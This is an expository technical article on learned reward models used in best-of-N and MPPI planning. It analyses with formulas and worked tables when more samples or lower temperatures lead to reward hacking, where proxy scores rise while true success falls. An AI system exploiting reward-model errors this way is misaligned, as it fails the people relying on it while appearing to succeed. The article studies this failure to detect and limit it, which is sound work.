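# Does planning with a learned reward stay reliable as the number of samples grows?

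## Learned rewards and the searches that use them

AI systems often choose what to do by sampling-based search. A robot's planner draws a batch of candidate plans, or a language model draws a batch of candidate answers. A second model scores each candidate, and the system acts on the ones that score best. This second model is a learned reward, a neural network trained on human judgements or demonstrations, whose score estimates how well a candidate would satisfy people. The true reward is the quantity being estimated, such as whether a drawer opened, whether an answer is correct, or the verdict of an evaluator people trust. The search cannot access the true reward while choosing. The proposals are the candidates and the distribution they come from.

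Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, trained simulated robot arms on jobs such as putting a cereal box in the right bin. In each round of planning, the robot draws 256 variations on the plan that its base policy supplies, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and acts on the best one. The same planner could draw 2,048. The extra 1,792 plans could hardly hurt if the score were flawless, but if it is flawed, they also give the planner more chances to pick a plan that scores well only because the score is wrong about it. The best score in the batch tends to rise in both cases, so an engineer cannot use it to tell which case applies.

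### How a reward is learned

Most learned rewards come from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for robots. They showed people two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their network gives a reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each observation and action in a clip $\sigma$, and the sum over the clip determines how likely a person is to prefer it:

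$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like Elo ratings in chess. Only the gap between the two sums matters. A clip one point ahead should win 73% of comparisons, and a clip two points ahead should win 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula. A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues threw out pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

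The recipe for language models is nearly the same. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a person sees a prompt $x$ and prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, and training maximises the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

over all the recorded pairs. The network is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number.

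Adding five points to every score leaves the training likelihood unchanged, so a learned reward has no natural zero and a high score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The likelihood also covers only labelled pairs. A reward model can therefore accurately predict those labels, and held-out labels of the same kind, while being badly wrong about search candidates unlike any in the data. Liu and colleagues make this point about accuracy tests in general, because optimisation changes which outputs appear and a good result on the old distribution does not guarantee a good result on the new one. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by collecting fresh comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, which they found kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward.

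Rewards can also be learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons. Jain and colleagues train a discriminator to give high scores to states from expert demonstrations and low scores to states from the robot's own attempts, and they update it as the robot improves.

### Best-of-N

The simplest search draws $N$ candidates from a policy $\pi$ and keeps the one with the highest learned reward:

$$y_1, \dots, y_N \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y^* = \arg\max_{i \le N} \hat r(x, y_i)$$

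A learned reward that ranks finished answers or single actions in this way is usually called a verifier. Best-of-N is popular largely because it needs no further training of the policy and works with almost any model. Setting $N = 1$ turns selection off and gives a no-search baseline against which any gain or loss should be measured.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a softer version of best-of-N that picks one of the $N$ answers at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. Depending on the growth rate, the rule ranges from ignoring the scores to ordinary best-of-N.

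### One step of MPPI

A robot's plan is a list of numbers, such as joint movements or steering angles, so a planner can average several plans, which it could not do with answers in English. Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI) relies on this averaging. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track, re-planning about 40 times a second. Sampling 1,200 plans of 2.5 seconds each at that rate takes about 4.8 million queries to the model of the car every second.

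Williams and colleagues wrote the method in terms of costs to lower. With a learned reward the sign flips. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, run MPPI on a reward trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, and one step of their planner goes like this:

1. Take a base plan $U$ of $H$ actions. Theirs has 20 and comes from a policy trained to copy recorded behaviour.
2. Add random noise to it $N$ times, giving plans $A_1, \dots, A_N$. These are the proposals, and $N$ is normally 256.
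3. Roll each plan out from the current state, in a simulator or in a world model, which is a learned model of what follows from a sequence of actions.
4. Add up the predicted rewards along the way: $\hat J_i = \sum_{h<H} \hat r(o_h, a_h)$. Some planners, SAILOR among them, also add the estimate of a critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come after the plan ends.
5. Give each plan the weight $w_i = \exp(\hat J_i/\lambda) \,/\, \sum_j \exp(\hat J_j/\lambda)$.
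6. Average the plans with those weights, execute the first action of the average, discard the rest and start again from the new state.

Implementations differ in the last step. The race car's planner kept the unused part of its plan, shifted it forward by one time step and made it the next base plan. Bakshi and Bose's planner gets a new base plan from the copied policy each time.

The number $\lambda$ sets how much a difference in score counts. Williams and colleagues call it the inverse temperature, while later papers, such as *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) and *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), call it the temperature. A lower value means harder search under either name. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan, and MPPI becomes best-of-N over plans. At a very high $\lambda$,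 every plan gets the same weight, whatever its score.

Suppose a planner has just three plans. The learned reward is exactly right about A and B, and it overrates C by three points.

| Plan | First action | Learned return | True return | Weight at λ = 3 | Weight at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| B | +0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| C | +0.9 | 5 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

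With equal weights, the robot executes a first action of 0.17. At $\lambda = 3$ it executes 0.42, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ it executes 0.87, which is close to plan C's own action. The weighted average of the learned returns rises from 3.33 to 4.11 to 4.97, while the weighted average of the true returns rises from 2.33 to 2.59 and then falls to 2.07. The gentler search at $\lambda = 3$ helps because it mostly moves weight away from plan A, whose true return is low. The harder search at $\lambda = 0.3$ then moves the remaining weight from B to C, which has a higher learned return than B but a lower true return.

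Those averages are a simplification, because the robot executes a blend of the plans, and the return of that blend can differ from the average of the plans' returns. For example, if one plan passes a post on the left and another passes it on the right, a plan halfway between them can hit the post. Bakshi and Bose measured this difference and found it small on all but one of their tasks.

### Reward hacking and the shape of the curve

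Between the second temperature and the third, the learned reward rose under optimisation while the true reward fell. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimisation. Khalaf and colleagues define it for this kind of search as the existence of a turnover point, a threshold beyond which more search lowers the expected true reward although the learned reward keeps rising. They compare the mechanism to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is disproportionately likely to have overestimated the item's worth.

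Reward hacking has also been defined in other ways. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value but is rewarded only for the attic. Its reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although cleaning two rooms is worth more. Practically every imperfect reward is hackable under this definition once all possible policies are allowed, so it is little help in predicting what will happen with 2,048 samples. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition needs a threshold for the true reward. Their threshold, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, is the true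 return of the starting policy, so hacking has occurred when the policy that maximises the learned reward has a lower true return than the starting policy.

A success rate that climbs from 50% to 80% and then slips to 60% as $N$ grows is reward hacking by Khalaf and colleagues' definition but not by Laidlaw and colleagues'. Both definitions are useful to an engineer, since the first bears on when to stop searching and the second on whether to search at all.

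As a search tries more candidates, the true reward can rise steadily, rise to a plateau, or rise and then fall. All three patterns are easy to compute for best-of-N. Suppose every answer a model might give is ranked from lowest to highest learned score, and an answer's chance of being correct depends only on its percentile in that ranking. In the first case below, the chance equals the percentile throughout. In the second, it equals the percentile up to the 80th and stays at 80% from there, so higher scores no longer indicate better answers. The third case is like the first except that the top 1% of answers are all wrong.

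| Chance that the chosen answer is correct | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Plateau | 48% | 73% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rise, then fall | 49% | 76% | 79% | 51% | 8% | 0% |

The score in the last row is misleading for one answer in a hundred, too few to noticeably change the results of a test on randomly chosen answers. A sample of 16 usually includes none of these bad answers. A sample of 256 includes at least one 92% of the time, and selection then always picks a bad answer.

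The learned score behaves identically in all three rows. The highest-scoring of $N$ draws is on average at percentile $N/(N+1)$, which rises from 50 to 80 to 94 to 98 as $N$ goes from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64, and can then rise little further. A plateau in the learned score is therefore no evidence of a plateau in the true reward. Between 64 and 256 samples, the average percentile changes by less than two points, while the success rate in the last row drops from 51% to 8%. A plateau in the true reward also needs careful interpretation, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and a flat curve near that limit may only mean that little improvement was possible.

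Real systems also produce these shapes, sometimes on the same problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the performance of standard best-of-N with a language model rises and then falls as $N$ grows, while performance with a more pessimistic scoring rule keeps improving. Khalaf and colleagues add two possibilities, a dip followed by a recovery and a decline from the first step. Bakshi and Bose observed the latter on two robot tasks.

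Performance may fall as samples increase for reasons other than the learned reward. The planner may look too few steps ahead, or its noise may knock the robot over. Bakshi and Bose therefore repeat each search with the true reward in place of the learned one. If performance then rises where it had fallen, the learned reward is at fault. On one of their tasks, a simulated one-legged hopper, performance also falls with the true reward.

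Two studies seem to disagree about what happens when a robot searches harder. Jain and colleagues trained their system with 256 samples per round of planning, tested it with up to eight times as many, and saw no decline in performance. Bakshi and Bose kept the number of plans at 256, made the search harder by lowering the temperature, and found that this reduced the true return by up to 76%.

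## What more samples do to the strength of the search

Drawing more plans and lowering the temperature both seem to strengthen the search, and Jain and colleagues describe their number of plans as analogous to the N in best-of-N. Comparing the two requires a measure of how strongly a search optimises the score, and sample count alone is a poor one. A better measure is the distance moved, or how far selection shifts the distribution of candidates away from the proposals.

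### Distance moved under best-of-N

The usual measure is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\ln (p/q)]$, where $q$ is the distribution of proposals and $p$ is the distribution after selection. It is zero when selection changes nothing. For best-of-N, it follows from the percentiles of the learned score. A random proposal is equally likely to land at any percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ has density $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ draws must all fall below it. So

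$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The quality of the learned reward does not affect how far the search moves the distribution of answers. A reward that ranks answers by a fixed but meaningless rule moves the distribution exactly as far as a good one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make that answer certain, so the true KL never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, while the formula gives 6.63 at 2,048 samples. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when every answer has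 its own score and the scores are continuously distributed, so that two draws never tie. Robot plans with random noise added come close to meeting this condition. For a language model, the formula works if the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice in a batch. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the KL by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ if no answer has a probability above $\delta$. At 2,048 samples, this bound is useful only if $\delta$ is well below one in eight million, which is easy for a long essay but impossible for a yes-or-no reply.

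The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(p\|q) = \mathbb{E}_q[(p/q - 1)^2]$, penalises large changes in probability much more heavily, and its square root also serves as a distance. Its value for best-of-N depends on which distribution it is measured from. Mroueh measures it from the policy that generates the proposals and gives $\chi^2 = (N-1)^2/(2N-1)$, which is again exact without ties and otherwise an upper bound. Bakshi and Bose measure it from the batch that the planner drew, in which each plan starts with weight $1/N$. Choosing one plan multiplies its weight by $N$ and sets the rest to zero, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{\chi^2} = \sqrt{N-1}$.

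| N | KL | √KL | √χ² from the policy | √χ² from the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 11.3 | 16.0 |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 32.0 | 45.2 |

Going from 256 samples to 2,048 raises √KL by a fifth and nearly triples √χ². Which number matters depends on the question.

Mroueh shows that selection raises the average learned reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ if the tails of the learned scores are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. This limit is 3.0 standard deviations at 256 samples and 3.6 at 2,048. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also plotted their language-model results against √KL.

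Bakshi and Bose prove that if the learned reward's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across the batch, the true gain can fall short of the learned gain by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This limit is $16\sigma_e$ when choosing the best of 256 plans and $45\sigma_e$ when choosing the best of 2,048. The shortfall would reach the limit only if the errors were concentrated on the winning plan, so ordinary errors cause a much smaller one. Still, the possible loss grows much faster than the possible gain as the number of samples increases.

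When selection changes the policy only slightly, the choice of divergence for measuring the change hardly matters. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) explains that the chi-squared divergence (χ²) is a quadratic approximation to every divergence in the family that includes KL, so KL is about half of χ² for small changes. This still holds for best-of-4, where KL from the policy is 0.636 and half of χ² is 0.643. At 256 samples it no longer holds, since KL is 4.5 and half of χ² is 64.

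### More samples at a fixed temperature

MPPI behaves differently. In the earlier example of plans A, B and C at $\lambda = 3$, if the planner draws 3,000 plans, 1,000 of each type, each plan has a thousandth of its old weight. The three types still have total weights of 0.13, 0.36 and 0.51, so the robot executes the same first action of 0.42. Best-of-N with the same proposals picks the overrated plan C 33% of the time with one random draw, 70% with three and 99.8% with 16.

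The general argument takes one line. Dividing the top and bottom of MPPI's weighted average by $N$ turns both into sample averages, which converge to expectations as $N$ grows:

$$\sum_i w_i A_i = \frac{\frac1N\sum_i e^{\hat J_i/\lambda} A_i}{\frac1N\sum_i e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\hat J(A)/\lambda} A\big]}{\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\hat J(A)/\lambda}\big]}.$$

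The right-hand side is the mean of a tilted distribution, $p_\lambda(A) \propto q(A)\, e^{\hat J(A)/\lambda}$, which does not depend on $N$. With more samples, the estimate of this mean becomes more accurate but the mean stays fixed, so the distance moved levels off. Lowering $\lambda$, by contrast, changes the tilted distribution.

Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, bound the remaining sampling error. For a plan of $H$ actions with $m$ numbers each, none larger than $u_{\max}$, the executed average lies within

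$$4u_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{mH}{N\delta}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(p_\lambda\|q)}$$

of its limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. Four times as many samples halve the bound. On a simulated four-link arm threading a narrow passage, they held the temperature at 7 and raised the sample count from 500 to 50,000, and the error fell at about this rate. In separate tests, a lower temperature brought the limiting plan closer to the best plan but generally made it harder to estimate from 5,000 samples.

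Their cost function was given, so the plan with the lowest cost really was the best one. With a learned reward, the same mathematics leads towards the plan with the highest learned return, even when errors in the reward make that return too high. In *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) split a planner's error into a sampling error and a bias caused by the temperature, and they lower the temperature over repeated rounds to remove the bias. When the score is unreliable, some of that bias is worth keeping because it holds the plan near the proposals.

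The number of samples needed for the strength of the search to level off depends strongly on the temperature $\lambda$. Suppose the learned returns of the proposals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Tilting then raises the mean learned return by $s^2/\lambda$, the KL is $s^2/2\lambda^2$, and $1+\chi^2 = e^{s^2/\lambda^2}$. By Lei and colleagues' bound, the sample count must grow in proportion to $1+\chi^2$ to guarantee the same accuracy.

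| Temperature | Limit of the gain in learned return | Limit of √KL | Best-of-N with the same KL | 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = s | 1 s | 0.71 | N between 3 and 4 | 2.7 |
| λ = s/2 | 2 s | 1.41 | N ≈ 19 | 55 |
| λ = s/3 | 3 s | 2.12 | N ≈ 244 | 8,103 |

At $\lambda = s$, a planner with 256 samples is near its limit, and using 2,048 would barely change its average behavior. At $\lambda = s/3$, even 2,048 samples are too few to get near the limit. A handful of plans hold most of the weight, so the planner acts much like best-of-N and extra samples still strengthen the search. At zero temperature, MPPI is best-of-N over plans, so the effect of adding samples never levels off.

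The same trade-off holds for language models. A softer version of best-of-N picks one answer at random using MPPI's weights. The KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the actual one then shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). For rewards between 0 and 1, a temperature of at least $1/\ln(1+4N\varepsilon)$ keeps that divergence below $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the lowest such temperature is 0.41 at 256 samples and 0.23 at 2,048, so using eight times as many samples lowers it by a little less than half.

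A small batch also limits the effect of a low temperature, since one round of selection can at most pick the top candidate in the batch. Khalaf and colleagues found that with few samples, soft best-of-N did not reach the turnover point at any temperature.

### Elites, repeated rounds and wider noise

A common extra step in robot planners is to discard all but the $k$ best-scoring plans, called elites, before averaging. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind, in which the sample count matters at every temperature. If the elites share the weight equally, the chi-squared distance from the batch is $\sqrt{N/k-1}$. Keeping 32 elites out of 256 plans gives a distance of 2.6, and keeping 32 out of 2,048 gives 7.9. If a planner instead keeps the top eighth of its plans, the distance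 stays at 2.6 however many it draws.

Their planner also works in rounds. After each round, it centres the next batch on the weighted average of the elites and sets the noise to match their spread. At the next time step, it reuses the old plan, as the race car's planner did. Jain and colleagues' planner also refits its mean and spread over several rounds.

Additional rounds of sampling can move a search much further from the original proposals than extra samples per round can. Suppose the learned return rises steadily in one direction and each round moves the plan that way by one standard deviation of the noise. If the noise keeps its width, six rounds move the plan six standard deviations. Each plan in the first batch had about a one-in-a-billion chance of landing that far out. The KL from the original proposals is then $6^2/2 = 18$, and best-of-N would need about 180 million samples to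 match it. Real planners usually travel less far because their noise narrows as they go, but the number of samples per round still doesn't account for the effect of repeated rounds.

*GEM-MPC* (Serra-Gomez and Moerland, 2026) also changes the proposals. It runs two searches in parallel, each with half the plans, and mixes in candidates from learned policies. The robot then follows whichever of the two final plans has the higher predicted return, which adds another selection step.

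The width of the noise matters because the strength of the search depends on the temperature relative to $s$, the spread of the learned returns. If the learned return changes linearly with the plan, doubling the noise doubles $s$ and, at a fixed temperature, quadruples the KL. Doubling every score has the same effect. Anything else that spreads out the returns also raises the KL, and a longer planning horizon can do this because it adds up more rewards. Two planners with $\lambda = 0.1$ may therefore search with very different strengths.

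Best-of-N has the opposite problem, since its KL depends only on $N$ and not on the noise width. Doubling the width can put the chosen plan twice as far from the base plan at the same KL, perhaps in states that the labelled data never covered. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey of these planners, concludes that even with exact costs, researchers have not fully separated the effects of sample count, temperature, noise width and cost shape on convergence.

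### The executed plan is an average

MPPI executes a blend of the plans it scored, and this blend can be worse than every one of them, as in the example of the post, but it can also be better than all of them. If one plan drifts out of a lane to the left and another to the right, their average may stay in the lane.

Bakshi and Bose separate these effects. Let $U$ be the base plan, $\bar A$ the executed average and $J$ the true return. Then

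$$J(\bar A) - J(U) = \Delta - c + \alpha.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gain from weighting some proposals above others. The loss from noise, $c$, is how much worse the average proposal does than the base plan. The averaging term, $\alpha$, is the return of the blended plan minus the weighted average of the individual plans' returns. It cannot be negative if the true return is a concave function of the plan, and it approaches zero as the weight concentrates on one plan.

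Averaging plans can greatly increase returns. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, planners that executed a single plan drawn according to the weights earned returns of 167 to 265. Standard MPPI, which averages the plans, earned 480 at $\lambda = 3$. It earned 262 at $\lambda = 0.01$, where its average is close to a single plan.

Changing the number of samples or the temperature also changes the random noise in the executed plan, which makes both kinds of experiment harder to interpret. Averaging 256 equally weighted plans cuts this noise to a sixteenth, and averaging 2,048 cuts it to about a forty-fifth. A larger batch can therefore raise the true return even if the learned reward is worthless. Lowering the temperature brings the noise back and also gives the reward's errors more influence. If the true return falls at low temperature, some of the decline may therefore come from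 noise, which would also affect a planner using the true reward.

At a moderate fixed temperature, with one round and no elites, a sweep over $N$ therefore mostly tests whether sampling noise was hurting the planner. The mathematics predicts a flat curve in that case, even for a badly flawed reward. A sweep over temperature instead tests whether the plans that score highest in the batch are actually good. Jain and colleagues' planner refits over several rounds, so their eightfold increase in samples falls somewhere between a single-round sweep and best-of-N. It does not amount to eight times the optimisation, since even under plain best-of-N it would have raised √KL only from 2.13 to 2.57.

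A planner can measure the strength of each round from its weights, with almost no extra computation, as $\ln N + \sum_i w_i \ln w_i$. This is the KL divergence of the weights from an equal split, and Bakshi and Bose plot true return against its square root. A planner that works in rounds must also record how far its final plan has moved from the first batch.

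## When theory predicts a rise, a plateau or a fall

The distance moved measures how strongly a search favours high learned rewards. Whether the true reward also rises depends on the errors in the learned reward. Some theorists assume particular distributions for the scores and errors and predict the whole curve of true reward. Others assume only that the errors have a certain average size and work out the most damage such errors could do. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reward model, because the worst possible errors may be very different from the usual ones.

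For best-of-N, a prediction needs only one function, $m(u)$, the average true reward of proposals whose learned score is $u$. The expected true reward of the chosen candidate is the average of $m$ over the distribution of the winning score. More samples push the winning score up, so they cannot lower the expected true reward if $m$ never decreases. In the earlier table of three patterns, the plateau came from an $m$ that levelled off at high scores, and the fall came from an $m$ that dropped there. Prediction is difficult because $m$ matters most at scores that few random proposals reach.

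### Independent errors and the optimizer's curse

Suppose the learned score is $U = V + X$, where the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$. Then $m(u)$ is a straight line through zero with slope $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2)$, and the winner's expected true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] = \rho\,\sigma_V\, z_N, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_V}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}}.$$

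Here $\rho$ is the on-proposal correlation, and $z_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. It is 1.03 for four samples, 2.83 for 256 and 3.44 for 2,048. A poor reward model makes the gain from search grow more slowly but doesn't make it fall. With a correlation of 0.1, the gain is a tenth of what a perfect scorer would give, and it still grows with $N$. Going from 256 samples to 2,048 adds only 22% to the gain, which a small experiment could easily miss.

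The winner's score still overstates its true reward. If $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are equal, half of the winning score is error on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the recommended option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten.

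Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the winning option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

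The curse is a gap between the score and the result, and selection can still improve the result. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, against 33% for a random choice, but the chosen option's true value still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported this shortfall as 0.22, an error that Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) traced to their simulation.

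Errors that the options share cause less disappointment. If an analyst overestimates the amount of oil in a field, every plan for developing the field looks better than it should, but the ranking of the plans may not change. Similarly, a reward model that adds three points to every plan in a batch doesn't change which plan the planner chooses.

Smith and Winkler's solution is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation. This corrects the forecast, but if all candidates have the same prior and error spread, it leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-N picks the same winner. The choice changes when some candidates have noisier scores than others.

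### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which makes extreme values much more likely than under a normal distribution. Suppose the true reward is standard normal and the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x \geq 1$. A candidate could reach a score of 10 through error alone, since an error of at least 10 has a probability of one in a thousand. It could also reach 10 if its true reward and error both exceed 5, but the probability of that is about two in a billion. Almost every candidate with a score above 10 therefore has an ordinary true reward and a huge error. With normal errors, a high score is far more likely to come from two moderately large values than from one enormous one.

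Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of candidates scoring above a threshold $t$ returns to the average of all candidates as $t$ grows. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward above the threshold grows without bound. Both results also apply to best-of-N, because the winner's score exceeds a threshold set by the best score among the other candidates.

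If errors in the learned reward are independent of the true reward, best-of-N cannot do worse on average than no search, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. Raising a candidate's true reward, while holding its error and the other candidates fixed, can only help it win, so the winner's expected true reward is at least average. The gain from search can still rise and then vanish, which counts as reward hacking under Khalaf and colleagues' definition.

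Limiting the KL divergence is also a poor safeguard when the learned reward has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues' construction moves a probability of $c/t$ to candidates with scores above $t$. This raises the average score by about $c$ or more, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. A policy can thus reach any average learned reward with almost no KL divergence, and its true reward need not improve. MPPI has a related problem, because its levelling-off with more samples relies on $e^{\hat J/\lambda}$ having a finite expectation, and a heavy-tailed learned return makes that expectation infinite at every temperature. With power-law tails, the top plan gets nearly all the weight as the batch grows, so a fixed temperature no longer limits the search.

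Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. Its scores for 16,000 answers from the language model Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token strings with extreme scores. Using the best of these strings for 1% of answers would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35, which best-of-N would reach with about 1.7 million samples. This is evidence against heavy tails in the scores, and indirectly against heavy tails in the errors, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

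*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the word "heavy" differently. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, and it calls the tail heavy when many candidates score close to the maximum. The paper compares the exponential weights of soft best-of-N with gentler weights that grow in proportion to the score. Its bounds favour exponential weights when high scores are rare and the gentler weights when high scores are common. These bounds are upper limits on the loss, so they show which method has the better guarantee in each case, but the actual losses could rank the other way.

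### Errors that depend on the true reward

Light-tailed errors do not prevent failure if their size varies with the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. Candidates with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The score is unbiased at every level of true reward. Among candidates scoring above 1, the average true reward is 0.74, but among those scoring above 4 it is only 0.32, because nearly all of them are candidates from the middle range with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, the average slowly climbs back towards 1, rather than tending to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because middle-range candidates with true rewards near 1 need smaller errors to pass the threshold. With independent light-tailed errors, the average would instead grow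 without limit.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same kind of dependence for tasks where every answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If a fraction $p$ of the model's answers are correct, a batch of $N$ holds about $pN$ correct answers and $(1-p)N$ incorrect ones, and each group's top score rises as $N$ grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for large $N$ these top scores depend only on the upper tails of the two groups' score distributions. The success rate approaches 100% if the correct answers have the dominant tail and zero if the incorrect answers do.

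The start of the curve depends on something else. Let $q$ be the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Going from one sample to two changes the success rate by

$$S_2 - S_1 = p(1-p)(2q-1),$$

so the second sample helps exactly when $q$ is above one half. Combining the two conditions gives Yano and colleagues' four phases, whose typical curves match the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues list.

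| Random correct answer usually outscores a random incorrect one | Group with the dominant upper tail | Typical curve as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises throughout |
| No | Correct | Falls, then recovers |
| Yes | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
| No | Incorrect | Falls throughout |

A test that compares random correct and incorrect answers estimates $q$, so it can predict whether a second sample will help. However, it cannot distinguish the first row of the table from the third.

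If both groups have normally distributed scores, the third row applies when correct answers have the higher mean, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, and incorrect answers have the larger spread, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. (In several real reward models that Yano and colleagues examined, incorrect answers often did have the larger spread.) The top score of a group with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Write $d$ for the gap between the means, $\mu_c-\mu_w$, and $g$ for the gap between the spreads, $\sigma_w-\sigma_c$. Setting the two groups' top scores equal and solving for $N$ gives the turnover formula:

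$$N^\star = e^{\,d^2/(2g^2)}.$$

With a mean gap of 1, the turnover comes at about 259 samples if the spreads differ by 0.3 and about 7 if they differ by 0.5. If they differ by 0.2, it comes at about 268,000, more than most systems will draw. The formula is hard to use with estimated spreads because the exponential magnifies small errors. An estimate of 0.28 to 0.32 for the spread difference puts the turnover anywhere from 132 to 589 samples.

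Yano and colleagues describe $N^\star$ as the scale at which the top incorrect score catches up with the top correct score, not as the exact best sample count. $N^\star$ was close to the best count in their tests on synthetic data, but the two can differ widely. Suppose half of all answers are correct, correct answers score 1 higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. The formula then gives $N^\star = 259$.

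| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen answer is correct | 50% | 68% | 71% | 69% | 64% | 53% |

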